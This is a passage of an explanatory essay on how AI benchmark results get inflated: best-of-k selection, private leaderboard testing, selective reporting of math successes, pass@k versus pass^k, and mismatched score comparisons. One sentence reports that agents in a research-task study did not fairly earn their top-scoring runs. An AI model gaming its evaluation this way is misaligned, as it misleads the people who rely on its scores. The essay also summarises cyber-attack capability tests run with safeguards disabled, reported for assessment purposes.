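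They then simulated the effect on ratings by generating battles for variants with an average true rating of 1200 and recording the highest resulting rating. The main text of the paper reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary box reports about 100 points from testing only 10. These figures are inconsistent, since the gain grows with the number of variants. In a second simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted one.

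Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. In March 2025, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names, without telling the organisers they were identical. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some internal benchmarks.

| Models entered | Lower rating | Higher rating | Gap | Other models ranked in between |
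|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1052 | 1069 | 17 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1059 | 1097 | 38 | 9 |

Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 20 to 30 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the gap between the identical copies is 1.1 standard errors, which chance alone could easily produce. The gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably a real difference in how much voters liked them.

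Private testing also gives companies user prompts they can use for training. Singh and colleagues collected about three times as many prompts by entering three variants instead of one. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

### The operator's reply

The site's operator, then called LMArena, rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It denied having a secret policy and pointed to rules it had published in March 2024 under its earlier name, LMSYS (2024). Under those rules, it would test an unreleased model under an anonymous label, share the result privately and let the developer withdraw. But LMArena also promised to state explicitly that developers may test multiple variants, which suggests that the older rules had not made this clear.

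LMArena also denied favoring large companies. It replied that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It objected that the training experiment provides little evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts graded by a language model. It also pointed out that the ratings of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

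The main disagreement was over the size of the advantage. LMArena argued that Singh and colleagues had picked the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and that the spread determined the result. It estimated that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes inflates the rating by about 11 points, and that the inflation disappears as new votes come in.

The two estimates can be reconciled because they measure different things. LMArena counted only the gain from luck, while Singh and colleagues counted the whole gain from choosing among variants. The best of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies that the variants' ratings had a standard deviation of about 27. Noise in the live experiment was only about 11 points. Based on those figures, about 42 of the 50 points would come from real differences between variants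 and 8 from luck.

LMArena regards the real part of the gain as a benefit, since it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is fair if the public gets the winning variant, but in Meta's case it didn't. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. LMArena then added the public version as a separate entry.

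The overstatement from a lucky rating shrinks gradually as new votes come in. If 3,000 votes from before the release overstate a rating by 11 points, the combined rating is still about 5.5 points too high after 3,000 unbiased new votes. The overstatement is largest at launch, when the developer announces the model.

LMArena promised to mark a model's rating as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of 30 April 2026, applies the rule to every model that went through anonymous testing, but requires only "enough fresh votes" rather than a specific number. A developer that shows a model on the site before its public release must now confirm in writing that the released model is identical. All developers can test multiple variants, with no numerical cap,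 and can still withdraw a variant and keep its result private. The leaderboard therefore doesn't show whether a model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

Testing unreleased models is widespread. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 400 public models and more than 300 tests of unreleased ones.

### Two hundred submissions to ImageNet

The practice of choosing the best of many versions predates chatbots. In the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, programs identified objects in photographs. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test images on their own server, and each team could submit predictions for scoring twice a week.

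On 2 June 2015, the organisers reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had exceeded that limit. According to ImageNet (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 over five days in March. The limit allowed a single account about 48 submissions over the whole period.

The organisers described two ways this could help a team. The team can submit many nearly identical programs and keep the one that happens to do best on the test images, which the organisers thought would give a small but potentially significant advantage. It can also use the scores to decide what to work on next, so that the test data gradually shapes the program.

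A rough calculation supports calling the first advantage small. With 100,000 test images and an error rate of 5%, the standard error of a score is about 0.07 percentage points, and the best of 200 independent programs with the same true accuracy would score about 0.19 points above it on average. Nearly identical programs make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. But leading teams can be only a few tenths of a point apart. The second advantage is harder to bound because each round of changes builds on the previous scores.

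The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. In a message published with the organisers' account, team member Ren Wu apologized for the "mistake" and confirmed about 200 submissions. South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test* reports that Baidu's own inquiry found a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the submission limit, and that Baidu dismissed the person responsible. AIwire (2015) identifies the dismissed scientist as Wu, who told the outlet that the team had broken no rules and that the cheating allegation was baseless.

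### The top score among many teams

The same bias arises even when every team follows the rules and submits only once. If a thousand teams enter a contest, the winning score is the highest of a thousand noisy scores.

In *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, Møllersen and Holsbø (2023) illustrate the effect of reporting only the best result with programs that try to predict coin flips. One program has a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. Among 1,000 independent programs, the chance that at least one does so is 18%. If only that program's result were reported, readers might conclude that it could predict coin flips.

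Researchers usually call the highest published score the "state of the art" and treat it as the level a new method has to beat. Møllersen and Holsbø argue that the term should mean the true performance of the best program, which is what users would see on new data. In simulations with 1,000 programs and 3,000 test cases, they set this true value at 90% and recorded the average top score.

| Programs | Average top score | Overstatement (points) |
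|---|---|---|
| Equally good and independent | 91.73% | 1.73 |
| Equally good, with related errors | 91.40% | 1.40 |
| Different in quality and independent | 91.29% | 1.29 |
| Different in quality, with related errors | 91.01% | 1.01 |

The bias is smaller when the programs differ in quality, because the weaker ones have little chance of coming first. It is also smaller when the programs fail on the same cases, because they then amount to fewer separate attempts. Møllersen and Holsbø suggest that the bias is therefore smaller in mature fields, where most teams use variants of the same model.

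Even so, an inflated top score can hide progress. In the simulation with equally good and independent programs, a new program with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would count as significantly better than a typical competitor in a direct comparison, but it would have only about a 10% chance of reaching the average top score of 91.73%.

Møllersen and Holsbø correct published results using shrinkage, a statistical method that pulls all the observed scores towards a common value. They simulate contests in which the shrunken scores are the true scores, and adjust the amount of shrinkage until the average winning score in the simulations matches the real winning score. Their estimate of the state of the art is the highest shrunken score.

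They applied this method to a 2024 Kaggle competition on predicting obesity risk, with 3,558 teams and 13,840 test cases. The winner's accuracy was 91.16%. If every team's observed score were its true score, the winning score in a repeat of the contest would average 91.59%, and the actual winning score would be improbably low. The observed scores must therefore be more spread out than the true ones. The method reduced the estimate for the best program to 90.50%, which about a quarter of the teams had reached or passed.

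The correction was much larger in a competition on detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs, where it lowered the winning AUC from 0.949 to 0.899. Fewer than 2% of the images showed melanoma, so the scores were very noisy. Møllersen and Holsbø note that this calculation treats the teams as independent, which exaggerates the bias. The method can also correct too little. In their simulations, it returned estimates between 90.5% and 91.3% when the true value was 90%.

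A high score can reflect more than luck. In a third competition, on diseases of the cassava plant, the winner was so far ahead of the other 3,751 teams that chance among many entrants was unlikely to explain the lead. There is also evidence that rankings change less than scores when methods are tested on new data. Møllersen and Holsbø cite work by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, who built new test sets for two image benchmarks in 2019. Accuracy fell by around 10%, but the best methods stayed in the same order.

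### Successes without a denominator

When a company announces that its AI has solved an open problem in mathematics, readers often don't know how many other problems the system tried, whereas a contest has a list of entrants.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains of severe reporting bias in the evidence on AI and mathematics, because "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that developers often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator".

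In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced in August 2026, for example, OpenAI put the cost of each of the ten results at under $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had solved one problem in ten, the cost per solved problem would be closer to $20,000.

For one of its own projects, Google DeepMind published the numbers that selective reporting leaves out. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running Aletheia from 2 to 9 December 2025 on all 700 problems then listed as open on a website devoted to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia's built-in verifier screened the answers, and mathematicians graded the ones it let through.

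| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answer passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 | 30% |
| Graders reached a definite verdict | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

A press release about four newly solved Erdős problems would have been true, and so would a claim that 63 of the 200 graded answers (31.5%) were correct. Either would give a much better impression of the results than the full table does.

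The graders found 137 of the 200 answers fundamentally flawed. Of the 63 correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Some of these versions came from errors on the website or in Erdős's own papers, but more often Aletheia had misread a technical term. Nine of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The team's experts thought none of the four new solutions was substantial enough for a research paper on its own.

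Checking the literature took the most work, and it repeatedly lowered the count of new solutions. At one stage the team believed it had nine. The count fell further after the team showed the results to outside experts, and again after it published them. *From Solvers to Research* still gives an earlier count of five new solutions and eight known ones. The reported successes of less careful projects may also shrink if anyone checks them.

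Even here, Feng and colleagues chose between runs once. Four of five mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof for problem 1051, but the fifth thought a key step was too loosely argued. The team could not settle the disagreement, so its paper presents a proof from another run, made for a separate experiment. The team disclosed this and released both outputs. The table also omits the number of correct answers the verifier rejected, because no human graded the 488 problems it filtered out.

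Feng and colleagues apply the same criticism to claims that AI is accelerating science. Such claims tend to rest on cases where the AI was faster than a person would have been. They leave out the hours people spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for earlier solutions.

OpenAI disclosed how many problems its model had been given for a larger release in October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, equal to about 9% of the number of problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within 24 hours because of errors. Mathematicians could not have checked the rest in a day, so the small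 number of withdrawals doesn't show that the other papers are correct.

A success rate also depends on which problems are in the denominator. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier search by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who ran an agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had translated into the formal language Lean. The agent resolved nine statements, or 2.5%. Because the collection includes partial questions and weaker variants, those nine statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved.

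Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of conjectures for their own benchmark before testing any model. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked the 68 open conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Five AI models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof that Lean accepts. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four solved none.

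Bloom had deliberately chosen hard problems, and his benchmark gives no credit for a correct argument that the model fails to translate into Lean. The 3% here and the 9% in OpenAI's release therefore don't show that the model behind the release was three times as good.

### Which benchmarks developers show

Developers also choose among benchmarks. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones. Of those benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. A few, such as GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, were widely used.

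Reporting only the most favorable benchmarks can create a lead where none exists. Suppose two equally good models take 20 benchmarks, each with 100 questions that either model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The difference between their scores on one benchmark has a standard deviation of about 7 points. If one model's developer reports only the five benchmarks where its model compares best, that model will appear to lead by an average of 8.6 points, even though every reported score is accurate.

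Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. Their data show how little developers' choices of benchmarks overlap, but not why. A developer may have a good reason to use an unusual benchmark, such as a model that generates video or a new test that is harder than the old ones. The study also covered only announcements and blog posts, and some of the missing results may be in the longer technical documents that developers publish alongside them. To detect selective reporting directly, a researcher would need the scores that a developer obtained but did not publish.

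## When is a score from several attempts the right measure?

A score from several attempts can be the wrong measure for a reader's decision, even when the developer reports every run. A system that succeeds one time in three may suit a researcher who can retry and check each result, but not an airline that lets it change bookings unsupervised.

| What someone wants to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
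| Will the next request succeed? | Pass@1 |
| Will at least one of k attempts succeed, when success is easy to recognise? | Pass@k |
| How good is the answer that a selector picks from k attempts? | Best-of-k score |
| Will the same task succeed k times out of k? | Pass^k |
| How much does one success cost? | Expected cost per success |

### When success is easy to recognise

If a user can check answers easily and with certainty, pass@k measures what the user can get from k attempts. A proof checker such as Lean allows this, as does a stopwatch when the task is to make a correct program run faster.

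Making up to k attempts costs at most k times as much as making one, and usually less, because the user can stop at the first success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/p. With p = 0.3 and a limit of ten attempts, the user succeeds 97% of the time and makes 3.2 attempts on average.

Impossible tasks greatly increase the number of attempts per solved task, because the user always makes every allowed attempt on them. If half the tasks have p = 0.3 and the other half have p = 0, the user solves 49% of all tasks and makes an average of 6.6 attempts per task, or about 13.6 per solved task.

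In a blog post, Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" because a fairly low k can make almost anything look good. For example, ten rolls of a die will produce at least one six 84% of the time. Brooker argues that people who use agents are far less forgiving, and regard an agent that worked once in ten tries as junk. He accepts pass@k where tasks are simple, the evaluator is reliable and no human is in the loop, because the chance of failure then falls exponentially as k increases, while the cost rises only linearly.

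The check also has to cover everything the user needs. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, compares two ways of grading an agent's work on real software issues. By automatic scoring, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 38% of them (±19 points). METR also examined whether each submission had working core functionality, adequate tests, proper documentation and clean code, and concluded that the automatic scores overestimated what the agent could do. A user who keeps sampling until the tests pass may therefore still have work to do. When the check accepts wrong answers, pass@k overstates what the user gets, and the checker's errors limit the result however many attempts are made.

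### Why tests for dangerous capabilities allow retries

A low pass@1 can be falsely reassuring when an attacker can try many times. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of carrying out a certain attack on each attempt. A tester who makes 12 attempts has an 89% chance of seeing no success, but an attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

*When Success Rates Mislead*, from the security firm Irregular, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $50 and works one time in fifty, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many attackers could afford. Irregular considers the measure especially relevant to hacking because attackers can target many systems and retry without consequence. Unlike pass@k, it doesn't require the tester to choose a value of k.

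Developers have tested models' hacking skills with repeated attempts for several years. OpenAI's system card for o1, a 2024 model, reports results from 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag task, in which the model has to break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string of text. Each attempt allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use. The model solved 46% of the high-school-level tasks and 13% of the college-level ones.

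A pass@12 of 46% is a poor guide to the success rate on a single try. Pass@1 would be only 5% if all the tasks were equally hard, but 46% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others. Publishing both figures would show how much an attacker's success depends on repeated attempts.

In a more recent test, retries made no difference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models on its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range has stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12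 runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

If a model succeeds in all 12 runs, the estimates of pass@1, pass@12 and pass^12 are all 100%. These estimates are still uncertain, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have a 5% chance of the same record. By the same calculation, a model that fails all 12 runs could have a success rate as high as 22%.

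### Can an attacker use the extra attempts?

The main objection to using pass@k to measure dangerous capabilities is that a real attacker may be unable to tell reliably which attempts succeeded. How much this matters depends on the kind of attack.

Hackers can often tell which of several attempts succeeded. Finding the hidden string in a capture-the-flag task confirms success, and an intruder can usually see whether a login worked. Checking is harder for biological weapons. Someone with ten sets of laboratory instructions, only one of them sound, would need equipment, skill and time to find out which, yet pass@10 would count this as a success. A better estimate of the risk would choose among the attempts using a method the attacker could plausibly have, and would account for the resources needed to test them.

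A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. According to Thesis9, no security team was watching the simulated network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a real company, a failed attack may alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack because someone notices. Each attempt then has an 18% chance (0.9 × 0.2) of ending in discovery. However long the attacker continues, the chance of eventual success is at most 0.1/(0.1 + 0.18), or about 36%, whereas without detection it would approach 100%. An attacker who can move on to another company, as Irregular assumes, starts again undetected at each one.

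A tester who wants to rule out a danger can reasonably use pass@k even if it overstates what an attacker could do, because a score near zero for a large k is still reassuring. A high score is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because the attacker may be unable to recognise the successful attempt or may be caught before making it.

### RE-Bench: many short runs against one long one

AI research tasks often come with a measured score, which makes it easy to choose among attempts. In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR compared AI agents with human experts on seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. Each task had a scoring program that the agent or expert could run while working. The human results came from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts.

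METR gave AI agents and human experts the same total time per task, let them divide it into separate attempts, and counted only the highest-scoring one. An agent could use eight hours for sixteen half-hour attempts, while a human expert could use all eight for a single attempt.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
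| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

A comparison at only one of these budgets would have been misleading. The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which helped them most when time was short. But each additional restart improves the result less, because the new run begins from scratch and has to beat the best earlier run. A person who continues for several hours can build on what has already worked.

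The 32-hour figure for humans is also a best-of-k score. It is the best of four eight-hour attempts, so it benefits from choosing among experts and doesn't measure what one person would achieve in 32 hours. The agents are now two years old, and the ratios no longer describe how AI compares with human researchers.

In more recent work on AI research tasks, some teams report a single run and others report an average over several runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's method for flight delays was to score the best of k runs on fresh data, which comes closest to what a user with a budget for k runs would do. A score is a reliable guide only if the agent earned it fairly, however, and the agent did not do so in the highest-scoring runs of their study.

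### When every attempt has to succeed

Some users can't benefit from retries. If an agent deletes the wrong customer record, it doesn't help that another attempt would have deleted the right one. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) distinguish capability (success on a single attempt) from reliability (consistent success over repeated attempts at tasks of varying length). They argue that existing benchmarks measure capability, but that systems in daily use need reliability.

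How much reliability a user needs depends on whether a person checks the work. *Key Findings*, from a Princeton project on agent reliability, suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose output a person reviews. For customer service or database management without review, it describes a 90% success rate as unacceptable if the other 10% of cases fail unpredictably. The project's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* measures the consistency, predictability, robustness and safety of 15 agents on two benchmarks. It finds that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability.

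Small error rates also build up over the steps of a long task. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, will fail more than half of 23-step tasks.

### Where do 97% and 34% come from?

If a system has a 70% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 0.7³, or 34%.

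Schmid (2025), in *Pass@k vs Pass^k*, presents the two figures as an invented example about an agent that changes flight bookings, with an assumed success rate of 70%. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, attribute the same figures to "empirical testing" and highlight the gap of 63 percentage points. They cite a text by Digital Applied on testing methods but don't specify the agent, benchmark or number of runs.

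The figures themselves suggest a calculation. For one task, the gap between pass@3 and pass^3 is

1 − (1 − p)³ − p³ = 3p(1 − p)

With p = 0.7, the gap is exactly 0.63. It would be smaller on a benchmark with the same average success rate whose tasks differ in difficulty.

| How an average of 70% arises | Pass@3 | Pass^3 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.7 | 97% | 34% | 63 |
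| Half the tasks have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.5 | 94% | 43% | 51 |
| 70% of tasks have p = 1, 30% have p = 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

A real agent could score 97% and 34% only if it had about the same 70% chance of success on nearly every task, which would be very unusual. Without details of an experiment, the two scores are best treated as a hypothetical calculation.

Pass^k measures consistency on the same task, so a system that always fails the same 30% of tasks is perfectly consistent. Schmid reads pass^3 as the chance of handling three consecutive booking requests, which is right when every request is equally hard. In the last row of the table, pass^3 is 70%, but three requests drawn at random from a large set of tasks would all succeed only 34% of the time, because each has a 30% chance of being impossible for the agent. A company with many different customers also needs to know the average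 success rate.

Schmid's formula for pass^k, which raises the observed success rate to the power of k, gives estimates that are too high on average when there are few attempts. It works well with 100 attempts, as in his example. But with only four attempts at a task whose true p is 0.7, it gives an average of 45% for pass^3 instead of 34%. This makes a system look better than it is, whereas the shortcut for pass@k makes it look worse. Counting groups removes the bias here too. If c of n attempts are correct, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k that contain only correct attempts.

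### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark designed to measure this kind of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) describes 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

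The main measure, family pass^4, gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. Faisal reports that the team sampled each question six times, with no web search or code. Six answers can form 15 different groups of four, and if one answer is wrong, only 5 of those groups are entirely correct, so a single mistake lowers the score considerably.

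Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and reached 100% on family pass@4, the at-least-once measure. Their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 at 92.4%, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The gap between a model's two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, so models with almost the same family pass@4 differed widely on family pass^4.

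GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families, roughly ten out of 136. Its single-attempt score was 97.8%. If every answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being correct, all 16 would be correct for only 70% of families, but the actual figure was 92.4%. Concentrated errors are better for users than random ones, provided users can learn which tasks to avoid. Tasks with pictures are the obvious ones to avoid, since 73% of all wrong answers across the models involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

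Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. This selection makes it easier to distinguish strong models, but it also makes the failure rate higher than it would be on an ordinary sample of easy questions. Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 432 of the 544 questions remain private, which should make it harder for developers to train on them.

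The results also don't show that people are more reliable than the best models. At least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and according to Faisal they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The top models' single-attempt scores are higher, although they also include the variants. A fair comparison would require people to answer all four questions in a family four times each, without remembering their earlier answers.

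## Can scores based on different numbers of attempts be compared?

In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which its new model, Grok 3, scored higher than OpenAI's o3-mini-high on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Grok 3 had 64 attempts at each question, while the score for OpenAI's model came from single attempts.

xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), labels Grok 3's 93.3% as cons@64, which means xAI submitted the most common answer from 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) also gives the single-attempt scores. The figure for o3-mini-high comes from MathArena.

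| Model | Single attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | Missing from the chart |

With one attempt each, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high. Voting across multiple attempts moved both above it and reversed the order of the two Grok models.

According to Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025), OpenAI employees objected that xAI's Grok 3 chart left out o3-mini-high's cons@64 score. Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the data was accurate and that OpenAI had published misleading charts too. OpenAI's charts had mostly compared its own models with each other. Mixing the two kinds of score in such a chart can exaggerate a company's progress, but it doesn't place it ahead of a rival.

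xAI had disclosed its method, and nobody showed that 93.3% was wrong. The chart just couldn't establish which model was better under equal conditions, because o3-mini-high with 64 attempts might have scored above or below 93.3%. An independent researcher later charted nearly every model at cons@64. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that the computing cost behind each score was still unknown.

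xAI didn't need the mismatch to show that its models were competitive. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini, without the extra attempts, beat o3-mini-high on the previous year's AIME and on two other benchmarks. The 2025 exam soon stopped separating the best models: GPT-5.2 scored 99% on it by December of that year, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

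OpenAI reported scores at two very different submission limits when it entered a model, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for high-school students. Each of the six problems has several subtasks. Contestants can submit up to 50 times per problem and see the official grader's result after each try. They keep their best score on each subtask, so human scores are already the best of several attempts.

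*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how o1-ioi wrote thousands of programs and a selector chose 50 to submit. Like AlphaCode's selector, this one grouped programs that gave the same outputs on generated test inputs. It then ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests. The system submitted programs for the hardest subtask first and moved on once it had full marks there.

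| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Selection | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | Random | 156 on average |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Groups and learned scores | 213 |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | None | 362.14 |
| o3, tested later | 50 | The 50 of 1,024 that used most computation | 395.64 |

Under the contest's own submission limit, o1-ioi placed in the 49th percentile. It reached the gold medal threshold of about 360 points only when it could submit 10,000 programs per problem. Choosing submissions with the selector instead of at random added 57 points, about 28% of the 206-point gap between random choice and the score with 10,000 submissions per problem.

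Even in this well-documented case, k is uncertain. OpenAI gives the number of programs as 10,000 per problem in one passage but 10,000 per subtask in two others. The per-subtask figure would make the total several times larger.

For o3, OpenAI submitted the programs that had taken the most computation to write. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that longer answers to mathematics questions were more often wrong, but it pooled easy and hard questions, and hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more mistakes. The finding may not count against OpenAI's choice, because a selector compares answers to the same question.

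Later systems reached gold level within the 50-submission limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human participants at the 2025 contest. The system used a group of general models, none of which were trained specifically for the IOI.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that an open model scored 439.28 points on the 2025 problems with up to 2,000 generated programs and 507.66 with up to 5,000. These counts are not comparable with o1-ioi's 10,000 because the Nemotron model's later attempts were not independent of its earlier ones. The system worked in rounds of 40 programs, and in each round the model received the official verdicts on its earlier submissions.

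### Six samples or 1,024

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview version of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The benchmark allows two guesses per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for the two sample counts that OpenAI had specified.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Listed cost per puzzle |
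|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $167 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 |

The extra samples raised the score on the semi-private puzzles by 11.8 points and cost about $453,000, or about $38,000 for each additional puzzle solved. Time per puzzle rose much less than cost, from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, presumably because the samples could run in parallel. ARC Prize doesn't explain how o3 turned its samples into an answer.

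The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts behind them. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the first published cost of the cheaper run on the public puzzles as $6,677. The preview had no price, so ARC Prize estimated costs from the prices of other models. It has updated its estimates twice and now lists $66,772 for that run. ARC Prize's current rate of $80 per million tokens fits the other three rows in its table, but the $66,772 figure works out to about $600 per million. At $80, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900, or $22 per puzzle.

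OpenAI never released this version of o3, so the December scores didn't describe a model customers could buy. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. By 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 98.5% on the same benchmark.

### What the footnotes of 2026 disclose

Announcements now include many more notes about how the developer ran the tests. The table compares the notes in OpenAI's announcement with those in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

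| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | The best score at any effort | The highest available effort, with exceptions |
| Attempts per task | Stated for SRE-Bench | No general statement |
| Parallel sampling and selector | No description | No description |
| Harness | Some changes described | Details left to the system card |
| Repeats and error bars | None stated | Details left to the system card |

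Anthropic fixes the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, before anyone sees a score, whereas OpenAI reports the highest score across settings. Choosing the setting afterwards introduces an upward bias known as the winner's curse. The bias is limited because more effort usually helps, so the highest setting would often produce the highest score anyway.

Anthropic's exceptions are hard to interpret. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Fable 5.2 at "xhigh" effort, although Fable 5.2 also has a "max" setting. On CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, the labs' scores come from different tasks, so they can't be compared.

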